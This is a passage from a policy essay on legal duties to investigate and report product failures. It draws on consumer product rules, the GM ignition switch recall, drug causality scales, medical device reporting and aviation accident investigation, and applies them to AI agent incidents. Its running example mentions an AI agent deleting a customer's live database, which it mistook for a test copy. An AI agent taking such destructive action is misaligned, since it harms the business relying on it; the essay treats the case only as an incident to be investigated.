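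Reputation can also give developers a reason to look. First, a clean result may be valuable. In the worked example, the search finds nothing 80% of the time, so looking pays despite the duty to disclose if customers would reward a credible all-clear with more than about $2.1 million in extra business. Second, silence can be damaging when outsiders know that a firm has looked. Polinsky and Shavell contrast their model with one by Grossman (1981) in which every firm knows the quality of its own product. In that model, the best of the silent firms always gains by disclosing, then the next best does, until none are silent. After a failure as public as the attack on Hugging Face, customers will assume that the developer has investigated and will take silence as bad news, but they will probably never hear of a twelve-person company's lost appointments.

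### What the law can do about ignorance

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to inform the Environmental Protection Agency immediately if it obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. This duty depends on information the company already has, and the section does not oblige it to test its chemicals. A different section allows for testing orders, but the agency has to take the first step. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (2010), by the law professor Albert Lin, proposes treating the failure to test as a public nuisance in itself, so that a court could order testing before anyone had proved an injury.

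American consumer product law defines the trigger for reporting in almost the same words as section 8(e), but the rules of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019) add imputed knowledge. The Commission treats a firm as knowing what it would have known if it had taken due care to check whether complaints were true, so ignoring a complaint does not protect the firm.

The rules also set a timetable of about three weeks, in which weekends and holidays don't count toward the deadlines. Once an employee who can see the significance of information has it, it should normally reach the person responsible for reporting within 5 days. The firm may then investigate for up to 10 days, or longer if it can show that it reasonably needs to. On the tenth day, the Commission assumes that the firm has everything a diligent investigation would have found, whether or not anyone investigated. Once the firm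 has information that reasonably points to a dangerous defect, it must report within 24 hours.

The purpose of this investigation is only to decide whether the firm must report. One example in the rules is a garage exhaust fan sold with the promise that it will start when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level. If the fan fails to start, it is defective even if nobody knows why. In the terms used for AI failures, the firm needs to establish attribution but not the mechanism.

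The rules also reduce the harm that disclosure does to a firm, which is F in the worked example. A firm can report without admitting that its product is defective, and may expressly deny that it is. The Commission does not routinely release reports until its staff have made a preliminary finding about the hazard.

If such rules covered AI agents, the developer in the veterinary case would have about three weeks to read its record of Monday's session. After that, the authority would treat the developer as having read it. The rules would not oblige the developer to look for defects no one had complained about.

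Courts have reached a similar result for cars. In 1983 the American government sued GM over 1.1 million cars whose rear wheels allegedly locked too early under braking. GM argued that the law required it to notify owners only after it had itself determined that the cars had a safety defect. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1983), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument, writing that a manufacturer could not escape its duty by declining, "however innocently", to reach its own conclusion. The same court's *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) confirmed that the duty arises if the manufacturer should have determined that a defect existed.

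However, GM won the case. After 113 days in court, with 33 witnesses and nearly 3,700 exhibits, the judge found that the government had not proved a safety defect, so there was no established defect that GM should have known about. Imputed knowledge helps an authority only if it can prove the defect, and that may require the authority to carry out the investigation that the company avoided.

The worked example illustrates this weakness. A penalty for failing to look can apply whether or not there was a defect, but imputed knowledge can lead to a penalty only when there was one, which is one time in five. If a hidden defect comes to light one time in ten, the total cost of detection under imputed knowledge would have to exceed $85 million, rather than $17 million, to make looking worthwhile. The table compares the rules, again with illustrative numbers.

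| Rule | If the developer looks | If it does not look | Better choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | Gains $0.7 million | No gain or loss | Look |
| Duty to report what it knows | Loses $1.7 million | No gain or loss | Do not look |
| The same, plus a $20 million penalty for not looking, with a one-in-ten chance of detection | Loses $1.7 million | Loses $2 million | Look |
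| Imputed knowledge, if every hidden defect comes to light and costs $12 million | Loses $1.7 million | Loses $2.4 million | Look |
| Imputed knowledge, if one hidden defect in ten comes to light and costs $35 million | Loses $1.7 million | Loses $0.7 million | Do not look |

A separate duty to investigate is therefore easier to enforce than imputed knowledge alone, because the authority only has to show that the developer received a report and did not follow it up.

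### The General Motors ignition switch

GM's best-known safety failure shows the harm that can result when an inquiry goes unfinished for years. From 2002, the company sold small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a driver's knee could turn the key out of "run" while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags could fail to deploy in a crash.

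GM had a duty to notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect was related to safety. According to the statement of facts that GM accepted in a settlement, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), the company opened six engineering inquiries in the five years from November 2004. It closed the first without action because none of the proposed repairs made "an acceptable business case". One of them, a small change to the key, would have cost less than a dollar a car.

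Much of GM's delay in recalling its cars came from misunderstanding. Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired to find out why the recall took so long, interviewed more than 230 witnesses. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), he told the U.S. Senate that the engineers of 2004 and 2005 did not realise that when the key turned and the car stalled, the airbags were disabled too, so they treated the stalling as an inconvenience and argued about whether a repair was worth the money. A higher penalty for concealment would not have helped, because the engineers thought they had nothing to conceal, but a duty to establish what happened in each crash might have.

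Other decisions fit the economic argument better. In 2005 a senior manager had the word "stall" removed from a bulletin to dealers because he wanted to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, though he knew customers would use that word. Dealers who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin, and only about 430 customers received the key insert it recommended.

People outside GM were the first to connect the ignition to the airbag failures. In February 2007, a police officer noted in a report on a Wisconsin crash that killed two teenagers that the ignition appeared to have been in the accessory position, which had kept the airbags from deploying. GM did not assign an investigator to the airbag failures until 2011, and he had made little progress by the following March. Then engineers visited a salvage yard and noticed how easily the key turned in one of the cars. They bought fishing scales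 to measure the force needed to turn it. The next day, one of them reported the switch as the probable cause.

The decisive test needed only scales for weighing fish and some scrapped cars. In the terms of the worked example, looking cost very little and disclosure cost a great deal, since it meant a recall that grew to about 2.2 million vehicles. GM still waited about 20 months after the test before telling NHTSA. Staff kept the matter outside the normal recall process because they wanted answers to every question that the regulator, the press and customers might ask. The engineer who had approved the switch also delayed the investigation by denying that he had changed it in 2006. He had made it stiffer that year without giving it a new part number. According to Valukas, GM staff did not understand that the switch had changed until 2013, after an expert working for a victim's lawyer took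 two switches apart and compared them.

By September 2015, GM had acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the airbags from deploying, and people had alleged many more. One of the 15 deaths occurred after the salvage yard visit. GM forfeited $900 million to settle the criminal case. Prosecutors had to rely on charges of fraud and concealment because Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a known defect.

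GM's civil penalty for late notification was $35 million, the maximum at the time. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) also bars GM, with no end date, from delaying a recall decision on the grounds that it has not found the precise cause or a remedy. Without such a rule, a company can use a duty to investigate as an excuse to postpone its report. OpenAI's month-long silence about the Medicare portal suggests that AI developers need the same rule.

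### Could a duty to look backfire?

Critics of a duty to investigate can also cite GM. The company repeatedly opened inquiries, so a law that only required it to open one would have changed nothing.

The worked example shows why a company might prefer a token inquiry. A real search costs the developer an expected $1.7 million, mostly from the risk of having to disclose what it finds. Having a junior employee fill in a form without opening the transcript might cost $20,000 and will find nothing. If the authority checks only that a form exists, the form protects the developer from the penalty as well as a real search would. The authority therefore has to be able to judge the quality of completed inquiries, at least in a sample of cases.

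Requiring developers to submit raw data can help with this. The Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall* says that car makers must send NHTSA consumer complaints, counts of warranty claims on specified parts, and reports from the field. If an AI authority received similar data, it could notice that a developer had closed forty complaints about deleted databases without finding a cause. But the data would not guarantee that the authority noticed. In 2007, NHTSA asked GM about airbag failures in the cars that GM recalled seven years later.

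Another objection is that even an honest inquiry may be inconclusive. *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal*, on the defence-side legal blog Schachtman Law, argues against legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's idea that courts should make companies study the risks of their products, noting that a single study of disease in a population rarely proves causation. The objection is weaker for AI agents, because a developer can run the same task hundreds of times in a week, whereas a study of a chemical's effects on people can take years. It still has some force when the developer no longer has the transcript or the model version involved.

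A company may also respond by trying to receive fewer complaints or keep fewer records of them. If each complaint starts a ten-day deadline, a developer has a reason to hide its complaint form or offer refunds for silence. It might have a chatbot answer complaints and then argue that they never reached an employee able to see their significance. The consumer product rules partly address this by also treating a firm as knowing what it would have learned by taking due care. They list lawsuits, test results and information from other companies among the things it should examine.

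GM's staff did learn to be careful about what they wrote down. In training slides from 2008, which NHTSA attached to its order, GM told engineers to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety" in reports, and to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". The World Socialist Web Site (2014) quotes a passage from Valukas's report to GM's board in which employees said they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. These habits suggest that a duty to investigate would achieve little unless it also required the company to keep records. They are not evidence that such a duty would make matters worse, because they developed under a duty to report.

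## How drug and medical device makers follow up reports and judge causation

A rule dating from 1985 requires American drug companies to investigate certain serious complaints and keep a record of what they did. Medical device makers must go further and evaluate the cause of every event they report. Both industries have spent decades working out how to decide whether a product caused a particular harm, a question AI developers now face.

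### From the first call to the 15-day report

Suppose a 54-year-old woman rings a drug company's help line on 2 March. She says she began taking its new migraine tablet in February, and that last week she "blacked out" in her kitchen and spent two nights in hospital.

Her call is a valid report if it contains four facts: an adverse event, a suspect drug, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), the European edition of a text that drug regulators agreed internationally, explains that "identifiable" means only that the person really exists. A patient's age or initials are enough, but a social media username is not. A message that twenty patients fainted is not a valid report until the company can link a faint to a particular person. The company has to try to obtain any of the four facts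 that is missing. The woman is both patient and reporter, so her report is valid at once.

The time limit starts on the day that anyone working for the company, including a contractor's call handler, has the four facts, even if that person doesn't understand their importance. Under the American consumer product rules, it starts only when the information reaches an employee who can recognize its significance.

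The company must also keep the woman's own words. It may add its own evaluation, but has to label it as such.

Next, the company checks whether the event is serious and whether it is unexpected. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, an event is serious if it involves death, immediate danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Other important medical events can qualify if the patient may need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. The woman's case is serious, and it is unexpected because the migraine tablet's label lists dizziness but not fainting. The company has 15 calendar days, until 17 March, to report it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). European law applies the 15-day limit to all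 serious suspected reactions, expected or not, and allows 90 days for non-serious ones.

A drug company does not have to decide whether its drug caused an event before reporting it. When a patient or doctor reports an event unprompted, the international guidance assumes that they suspect the drug, even if they say nothing about the cause. A company therefore can't delay its report by disputing causation. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act allows more room for such delay in non-fatal cases. The American drug rule, like the consumer product rules, lets a company report an event without admitting that its product was at fault.

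### What the company must do after it reports

The company must "promptly investigate" every event that it has reported under the 15-day rule. It must send the FDA a follow-up report within 15 days of receiving new information. If it cannot learn more, it should keep a record of the steps it took to try.

That record is a simple defence against token inquiries. An inspector may be unable to tell how hard a company tried to find out why a patient fainted, but can easily check how many times it phoned the doctor. The company must keep its records, including raw data and correspondence, for 10 years. If it fails to keep records or make reports, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval. For a company with a successful drug, that is a far greater threat than the capped fines in the AI laws.

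The American rule does not define "investigate", just as Article 73 does not define "necessary investigations", but the international text gives more detail. Under it, the reviewer should ask whether the evidence supports the diagnosis, whether doctors did the relevant tests, whether the timing fits, and whether anyone considered other causes. The company should then ask specific questions, preferably of the professionals who treated the patient. It should follow up serious, unexpected cases first.

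In the migraine case, the company asks the woman for permission to contact her doctor. It wants to know the dose, the dates, her other medicines, any history of heart disease and the results of the hospital's tests. The doctor does not answer a letter or a telephone message, and the company records both attempts. The doctor replies on 30 March, so the follow-up report is due by 14 April.

Module VI of Europe's Good Pharmacovigilance Practices, the detailed guidance on drug safety work, deals with such reluctant reporters. Companies should tailor their questions to what is missing and avoid asking for information they already have, because a long questionnaire may discourage a doctor from reporting again. For biological medicines, such as vaccines, they should try hard to get the batch number, since two batches can differ. Some reactions call for a special form, which a draft of the European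 Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Specific Adverse Reaction Follow-up questionnaires (Specific AR FUQ)* describes as a way to collect standardised, detailed information about one particular reaction. An AI developer could prepare a similar form to ask every customer who reports a deleted database about access rights, backups and other scripts.

Module VI still applies alongside the new international guideline, ICH E2D(R1). According to the European Medicines Agency's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026), the new guideline took effect in March 2026 with a transition period until 18 September, and work on a matching revision of Module VI was to begin during the year. The FDA adopted the guideline on 4 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Updated ICH Guidance for Postapproval Drug Safety Reporting*.

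Most of this work is at level 2, because the rule doesn't expressly require the company to run experiments. Using the answers to judge whether the drug caused the event is part of level 3.

### The evidence for and against a drug

Causality assessment is a structured judgement of how likely it is that a product caused a particular harm. For a drug, assessors rely mainly on five kinds of evidence.

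Timing comes first, because a drug cannot cause a faint that happened before the patient took it. The interval between the dose and the event also has to be plausible. An allergic reaction can begin within minutes of a dose, but a tumour that appears after two days of treatment almost certainly has another cause.

Dechallenge means stopping the drug, or sometimes reducing the dose, and checking whether the problem goes away. Improvement suggests the drug was responsible, but many illnesses get better by themselves. Dechallenge is also uninformative when the harm is permanent.

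Rechallenge means giving a patient the drug again to see whether the problem returns. If it does, that is strong evidence that the drug caused it, because the problem is unlikely to follow the drug twice by coincidence. Doctors seldom do this deliberately after a serious reaction because it could kill the patient. Much of the evidence therefore comes from people who restart a drug by accident. Rerunning an AI agent in a copy of the same situation is a form of rechallenge that puts no one at risk.

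Assessors also look for other causes, such as an illness, another medicine or, in the veterinary case, a colleague's clean-up script. They also look for a dose response. If the patient felt light-headed on one tablet and fainted on two, the drug is more likely to be the cause. However, some allergic reactions occur even at very small doses, so the lack of a dose response does not rule out the drug.

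The FDA's report form has fields for the results of dechallenge and rechallenge. The American rule doesn't specify how companies should weigh those results, and it doesn't require companies to judge causation for an unprompted report.

### The Naranjo scale

The best-known method of weighing this evidence is a questionnaire that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981 in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*. It has ten questions, an unknown answer scores zero, and totals can range from −4 to 13. A total of 9 or more means the drug is a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

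The last three columns of the table follow the migraine case as the company learns more.

| Question | Yes | No | First call | After the doctor's reply | After the second faint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received an antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
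| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 5. Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
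| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **2** | **6** | **9** |

After the first call, the company knows only that the woman fainted after taking the tablets. That is worth 2 points, which makes the drug a "possible" cause. The doctor then replies that she fainted only after doubling her dose, that the spells ended when she stopped taking the tablets, and that the hospital found no other explanation. These facts raise the score to 6, or "probable".

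In May, she finds the leftover tablets, takes two and faints again. This accidental rechallenge raises the score to 8, which is still "probable". Her doctor had fitted a small heart recorder after the first faint, and it shows that her heart paused for six seconds. This objective confirmation raises the score to 9, which is "definite".

Between March and May, the score for the same faint rose from 2 to 9 because people supplied missing information. The first four points came from the company's questions to the doctor. If the company had never asked, it would still have a "possible" case on file. The scale therefore gives a company that wants weak verdicts a reason not to follow up, which is why a duty to record follow-up attempts matters.

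The scale also treats the cause of some of the worst harms as uncertain. If a patient dies after the first dose, nobody can stop the drug and wait for improvement, give it again, try a placebo or change the dose. If the patient had never taken a similar drug, the remaining questions can add up to no more than 7 points, so the rating can't be higher than "probable". The weights are also a matter of judgement, including the choice to count a positive rechallenge twice as much as a positive dechallenge.

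### The WHO-UMC categories

The other widely used method comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which runs the organisation's global database of drug reports. An assessor compares the case with descriptions of six categories and chooses the one that fits, without using points.

| Category | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing is plausible, disease and other drugs cannot explain the event, and it responds plausibly when the patient stops the drug. It is a specific, recognisable medical event. Rechallenge is positive, if necessary. |
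| Probable or likely | The timing is reasonable, other causes are unlikely, and the response to stopping the drug is reasonable. No rechallenge is necessary. |
| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event. Information about stopping the drug may be missing. |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations. |
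| Conditional or unclassified | A proper assessment needs more data, or the assessor is still examining them. |
| Unassessable or unclassifiable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or check it. |

The last two categories are useful because they separate missing evidence from weak evidence. On the Naranjo scale, the woman's first call and a fully investigated case with a likely alternative cause can both be rated "possible". An assessor using the WHO-UMC method could class the first call as "conditional" while waiting for the doctor's reply, and might change it to "unassessable" if the doctor never answered. An AI authority would learn more from a developer that reported "unassessable, because we deleted the transcript" than from one that reported "possible".

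### How far assessors agree

Naranjo and colleagues designed their scale because experts often disagreed. They asked two physicians and four pharmacists to judge 63 suspected reactions independently, using only the words "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful". Pairs of assessors agreed in 38% to 63% of cases. When the same people used the scale's ten questions, agreement rose to between 83% and 92%.

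Some agreement occurs by luck, so researchers also use kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In this study, kappa rose from 0.21–0.40 to 0.69–0.86.

Later studies found less agreement. Arimone and colleagues (2005), in *Agreement of expert judgment in causality assessment of adverse drug reactions*, had five senior experts judge 150 pairs of drugs and events without a questionnaire, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.20). García-Cortés and colleagues (2008) tested the Naranjo scale on 225 cases of suspected liver damage from drugs. Two assessors using the scale agreed in 45% of cases, compared with 72% when they used a scale designed for liver damage. The two scales put a case in the same category only 24% of the time.

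A general questionnaire can therefore make assessors more consistent without working equally well for every kind of harm. Assessing liver damage requires questions about hepatitis and alcohol that the Naranjo scale does not contain. Deleted databases and dangerous medical advice would probably also need different questions, even if the same AI model caused both. Assessors who follow the same form can also agree and still be wrong, and there is seldom an independent way to find out what caused a patient's illness. AI developers have an advantage here because they can plant a known fault in a test system and see whether their investigators find it.

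### Why drug safety experts pool cases

Even a perfect assessment of one patient can't show how often a drug causes a reaction, so companies and authorities combine reports to look for signals. A signal is information that suggests a new risk, or a change in a known one, and deserves further study.

A common calculation is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

where a is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction, b is the number of other reports about the drug, and c and d are the same two numbers for all other drugs. Suppose a database holds 400 reports about the migraine tablet, of which 24 mention fainting, and 200,000 reports about other drugs, of which 2,000 mention fainting. Fainting accounts for 6% of the first group and 1% of the second, so the ratio is 6. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) proposed treating a ratio of at least 2 as a signal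 if there are at least three cases and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. The migraine tablet easily passes.

This does not mean the tablet makes fainting six times more likely. The database does not show how many people took the tablet without trouble. People with migraine might also faint more often than others, and a newspaper story can prompt a wave of reports. The same faint may be counted twice if a patient and her doctor both report it. A signal is a reason to look at the individual cases again and perhaps start a proper study.

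Comparing patients who took a drug with patients who did not can reveal harms that examining a single case could not establish. In a trial of the painkiller Vioxx that Bresalier and colleagues published in 2005, 46 of 1,287 patients taking the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 patients taking a placebo. Merck, the drug's maker, had withdrawn it in 2004 because of these results. About 20 of the 46 events probably would not have happened without the drug, but nobody could tell which ones.

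The Naranjo scale would not have helped assessors tell whether Vioxx had caused a particular heart attack. A 65-year-old smoker who had a heart attack while taking Vioxx would get 2 points for timing, lose 1 because smoking could explain the attack, and gain 1 for objective evidence. The total of 2 makes the drug a "possible" cause. An assessor who thought a similar patient on the placebo had taken Vioxx would have given him the same score.

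AI systems can cause the same difficulty when they do something slightly too often. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease he turns out not to have. The device may be working properly, since one in five patients given that prediction should not have the disease. But if it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is faulty. Each of the 70 errors looks like bad luck to an investigator who examines it alone.

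American drug companies must do some of this pooled analysis themselves. They send the FDA a periodic report every quarter for the first three years after approval and every year after that. Each one contains an analysis of the 15-day reports and a history of actions taken, such as label changes or new studies. A look-back review at an AI developer would be similar, except that the developer could also search stored transcripts for unreported failures.

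### Medical device makers must evaluate the cause

The American rule for devices is more demanding about causes. The Code of Federal Regulations section *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a manufacturer to report within 30 days if its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm. This covers some of the near misses that Article 73 leaves out.

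A device manufacturer is "responsible for conducting an investigation of each event and evaluating the cause". Unlike the drug rule, this duty applies to familiar failures as well as new ones. If the report is incomplete, the manufacturer must explain why and describe what it did to get the missing information. Anything it learns later goes into a supplementary report.

The rule also defines what a manufacturer "reasonably" knows to include what it has on file, what it could learn by contacting the hospital or other reporter, and what it could find out by "analysis, testing, or other evaluation of the device". A manufacturer therefore cannot use its own decision not to test the device as a reason to leave the cause blank, whereas the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would allow a developer to leave it blank for that reason.

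If the device rule covered the agent in the veterinary case, the developer would have to read the agent's transcript and test the agent. The rule is clearly at level 3, but it does not set a minimum number of tests or specify how certain the manufacturer must be, so a brief evaluation could satisfy its wording.

Drugs and devices differ partly because a hospital can send a broken pump back to the factory, whereas a patient has usually swallowed the suspect tablet. Even so, manufacturers often don't get the device. *Descriptive analysis of postmarket surveillance data for hip implants* notes that the suspect implant is unavailable for most reports, which makes the root cause especially hard to find. The developer of an AI system can in principle keep an exact copy of the product that failed.

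### What happens with AI-enabled medical devices

These rules already apply to some AI. The FDA has authorised hundreds of devices that use machine learning, for example to read scans or monitor heart rhythms. Incident reports about these devices show how well a strict duty to investigate works in practice, though most of the devices perform a much narrower range of tasks than a general-purpose language model.

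The reports are often poor. Babic and colleagues matched 823 such devices to 943 reports made between 2010 and 2023 and counted the blanks.

| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | Devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

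Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, so the figures may mainly reflect the habits of a few companies and their customers. One is a blood glucose meter that people use at home with an app, which could explain why so few reports came from identifiable professionals. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a similar concentration, with 489 reports for only 36 devices, about 5% of the devices it examined.

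It is often unclear whether a reported event was related to the device's AI. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices with AI functions and found that the problem was potentially related to AI in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

None of these studies counts how often the manufacturer found the cause. The nearest figure comes from *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, which found that manufacturers had evaluated the device in 37% of all 5.1 million device reports between 2015 and 2019. Most reports therefore did not record an evaluation of the device, even though a rule requires an investigation of each event. Some manufacturers may have investigated in other ways, for instance by interviewing the hospital. For products that consist only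 of software, the study gives 55%, but this number is hard to interpret because it is calculated as 21 out of 38, although the study counted 215 reports.

Investigations can fail because users do not cooperate. In one case that Babic and colleagues describe, the maker of the glucose meter wrote that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff. In another, the user never replied to several attempts at contact. The manufacturer had a duty to investigate but could not compel the customer to help. An AI developer would face the same problem if the booking company declined to share its database log.

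Other investigations found a different cause from the one that first seemed likely. HeartFlow, which analyses heart scans, told a hospital that a patient's result was negative, but the patient later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company found that one of its analysts had made a mistake and that the software had worked correctly. Without the investigation, the case would have looked like an AI failure. Investigations also found that some users of the glucose meter had made errors, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips.

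These explanations may be right, but they come from companies with an interest in clearing their products. Medtronic attributed some reported failures of its heart monitor to "user confusion" and others to the display of data, according to a trade press article reposted by Patsnap. The company concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal heart rhythm. But if many users misunderstand a display, investigators should try to find out why. Babic and colleagues suggest an independent investigation of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files the report, which might make the findings more credible but would delay the first warning.

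Better investigations of reported events would still miss failures that nobody reports. Doctors may ignore a useless AI tool without complaining to its maker. Researchers also have trouble finding the reports that do exist. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, examined 20 regulators' databases and found that most did not mark which devices used AI. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 45% of AI devices for radiology had received software version updates, so a report that omits the version may describe a product that no longer exists.

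### Why the drug method says little about mechanism

A drug can score 9 points on the Naranjo scale even if nobody knows how it causes harm. The questions about dose and blood levels provide hints, but no question covers what the drug does inside the body. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, which applies ideas from drug safety to medical algorithms, notes that the precise mechanism of some widely prescribed drugs remains unknown.

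Decades can pass between attributing harm to a drug and discovering how the drug causes it. Doctors linked the sedative thalidomide to severe birth defects in 1961, and its German maker withdrew it that year. Ito and colleagues identified a protein, cereblon, through which the drug causes such defects in 2010. Attribution was enough to justify taking the drug away from pregnant women, and waiting for this discovery would have been disastrous.

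Drug makers can often protect patients without knowing how a drug causes harm. They can add a warning, lower the dose, exclude certain patients or stop selling the drug. When the remedy depends on the mechanism, investigators need other methods. In 2008, investigators traced severe reactions among American patients to batches of the blood thinner heparin, and chemical analysis revealed a contaminant that resembled the real drug. A causality score for each patient could have linked the reactions to heparin, but it could not have shown that manufacturers needed to remove the contaminant from their supply chain rather than abandon the drug.

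AI developers can also remedy some failures without knowing the mechanism. The developer in the veterinary case could block all delete commands on live databases as soon as it had good evidence that its agent was responsible. But to retrain the agent not to mistake live databases for test copies, it would have to know that the agent had made that mistake. A score based on timing and rechallenge would not show this, or that a tester had warned of the problem six weeks before release.

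## How aviation investigates occurrences and accidents

Aviation investigators look for the mechanism and organisational cause of a failure as well as attribution. The work has two tiers. In the first, airlines and manufacturers analyse their own safety problems, most of which have harmed nobody, and send the important results to a regulator. In the second, an independent state body investigates accidents and the worst near misses, and the manufacturer takes part under its supervision. The first tier covers levels 2 to 4 of the five levels of obligation, and the second covers level 5.

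### How companies analyse their own occurrences

EU law defines an occurrence as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if not corrected. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, mechanics, design engineers, air traffic controllers and others to report occurrences that may pose a significant risk, even if nobody was hurt.

Suppose a mechanic finds a cracked bracket in an engine mount on 1 June. She has 72 hours, until 4 June, to tell her airline. If she reports it on 4 June, the airline has another 72 hours, until 7 June, to tell the authority. If the airline's analysis shows an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days of her report, by 4 July. The final results are due in principle within three months of her report, by 4 September.

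The airline must analyse the occurrences it collects, including those that staff report voluntarily, but it has to send the results only if it finds a risk. It must then correct any problem and monitor whether the correction works. The authority can ask for the analysis of any occurrence the airline has reported, and must make sure the airline does more if the correction is inadequate. Small companies may agree a simpler procedure with the authority or share the work with similar companies. Such arrangements might also suit small AI developers.

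The regulation's preamble calls for penalties for organisations that do not analyse the information they collect. The deadlines seem workable. A review reproduced by EU Monitor, a website on EU legislation, found no evidence that companies generally miss the 30-day limit, although many in the industry call it too short.

Manufacturers have further duties under rule 21.A.3A, published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. The company that holds the approval for a design must collect, investigate and analyse reports about it, including errors and near misses. It must report a possible unsafe condition within 72 hours of identifying it. If a deficiency in the design caused the occurrence, the company must "investigate the reason for the deficiency" and tell the authorities what it found and how it plans to correct it.

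If manufacturers had to investigate only when their design was at fault, they could easily avoid the duty, because they cannot know whether it was at fault until they have looked. In its guidance, EASA instead asks them to fully investigate reports about any part whose failure could be dangerous, whether or not the agency is involved. Within 30 days of notifying the authority, the manufacturer should give the cause, if known, and a risk assessment showing that the aircraft can fly safely until the repair is ready. EASA encourages manufacturers to finish within three months but warns them against rushing to meet that target without establishing the root cause. They should also keep all safety reports, because a report's importance may become clear only later.

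The American rule, 14 CFR 21.3, is weaker. In the Federal Aviation Administration's text (FAA, 2014), a manufacturer must report 13 kinds of occurrence, such as engine failures and fires caused by a defect, within 24 hours. Training material from ARSA (2023), a trade association for repair stations, still included that limit. But the 24 hours start only after the manufacturer "has determined" that a reportable failure has occurred. The manufacturer need not report a failure that it determines came from improper maintenance or use, and it must give the FAA the results of its investigation only if the FAA requests them.

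The FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* lists investigating safety events as a step in the process, but 21.3 contains no separate duty to find the cause. The aviation rule applies only once the manufacturer has determined that there is a defect, a condition that a court refused to read into GM's duty. A 2024 rule narrows the gap by requiring large manufacturers to run safety management systems, which include investigating incidents, by 2027.

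### An accident investigation, step by step

The second tier follows ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. Under the annex, issued by the United Nations' aviation agency, the only aim of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where an accident happens must investigate it through a body independent of its aviation regulator, since the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to the accident.

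An accident involves a death, a serious injury, major damage to the aircraft or its disappearance. Countries must also investigate serious incidents involving aircraft heavier than 2,250 kg. A serious incident is one in which an accident was highly probable, and according to the annex it differs from an accident only in its result. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, does not cover near misses.

In the United States, the independent National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. In November 2025, a UPS cargo jet lost an engine during take-off in Louisville and crashed, killing 15 people. The NTSB's investigation shows how the process works.

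**Custody of the evidence.** NTSB rules (2021) require the airline to preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records until the NTSB takes custody of them. Before then, people may move wreckage only to rescue someone, protect the public or prevent further damage, and should first photograph and sketch its position if possible. The airline must also keep its internal documents and memos about the accident until the NTSB releases it from that duty. Once the NTSB has custody, the investigator in charge decides who may see the wreckage.

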